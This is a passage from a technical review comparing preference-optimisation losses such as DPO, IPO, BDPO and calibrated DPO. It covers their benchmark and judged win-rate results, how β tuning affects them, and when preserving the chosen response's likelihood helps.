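BDPO came first in every column, and the protective losses beat DPO in seven of nine comparisons. But more protection did not mean a better score. The SFT term raised the chosen likelihood most in the curves described earlier, yet it came last on GSM8K. DPOP, which is designed to stop the chosen likelihood from falling, did slightly worse than DPO at 7B. Cho and colleagues ran each configuration once, and the standard error of a GSM8K score at this level is about 1.2 points, so only BDPO's lead on GSM8K is larger than the noise, and only slightly.

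### Knowledge tests and judged win rates

Chen and colleagues mostly used tests of knowledge and reasoning, while Gorbatovski and colleagues relied mainly on win rates judged by language models. Preference training can affect these two kinds of measure very differently. In Gorbatovski and colleagues' Mistral 7B experiments, IPO raised the length-controlled win rate from 6.9% to 24.5%. In Chen and colleagues' Mistral runs, the average test score stayed within 1 point of the baseline whenever training worked.

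Shi and colleagues found that models with a higher chosen likelihood did better on two sets of factual questions, NaturalQuestions and TriviaQA, but the judged win probability peaked at a lower likelihood. So a model trained with a loss that preserves the chosen likelihood could do better on a knowledge test but no better, or worse, when a judge evaluates its open-ended answers.

The two papers also tested different pointwise losses, though both included the pairwise losses DPO, IPO and SimPO. Gorbatovski and colleagues tested APO-Zero, NCA, Cal-DPO and ASFT, while Chen and colleagues tested DDRO and the DIL losses. Tuning gave most of Gorbatovski and colleagues' pointwise losses such small values of β that the weights on the chosen and rejected responses probably stayed nearly equal. DDRO and the DIL losses have no β to shrink, so their weights change substantially once a log-ratio reaches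 2 or 3. The poor results of Gorbatovski and colleagues' pointwise losses are therefore weak evidence about losses that strongly protect the chosen response.

A loss also doesn't have to be pointwise to protect the chosen response. Calibrated DPO still compares the two responses but weights them unequally, and it could in principle combine the advantages that the two papers report. Testing this would require tuning DPO with and without calibration over the same range of learning rates and β, then having a judge compare the models' answers.

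### Which data call for protection?

Protecting the chosen response's likelihood makes most sense when that response is better than what the model would otherwise write. Verified solutions and answers from a stronger model usually meet this condition. Human labels alone do not guarantee it, because a labeller may have had only two poor answers to choose from.

Both papers used UltraFeedback, in which each prompt has answers from four models and the chosen response is the one GPT-4 rated highest. That response is probably better than almost anything Pythia-2.8B would write, but it may be no better than Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's usual output. This difference would explain why most of the losses gained more from calibration on Pythia than on Qwen, but Pythia's learning rate was also 200 times as high, which makes harmful displacement more likely.

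The refusal data show that the source of the responses is not enough to decide whether to protect the chosen one's likelihood. Most of the chosen responses were already acceptable, and the probability they lost went to harmful answers. The models wrote both responses themselves, so judging by source alone, there was little reason to protect the chosen one. Developers can check where the probability goes by sampling from the model during training and measuring what replaces the chosen responses, in this case by tracking the refusal rate.

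The evidence for the pairwise advantage is strongest when tuned losses are compared on fixed preference pairs, using models of 7 to 8 billion parameters and a judge to score open-ended answers. The advantage also appeared on mathematics pairs at 14 billion parameters. Protecting the chosen response should help most when solutions are verified, but the mathematics result is weak evidence against it because NCA's best β on the 7B mathematics model was only 0.001, which again leaves its two weights almost equal. A fairer test on those pairs would add an SFT term or calibration to DPO.
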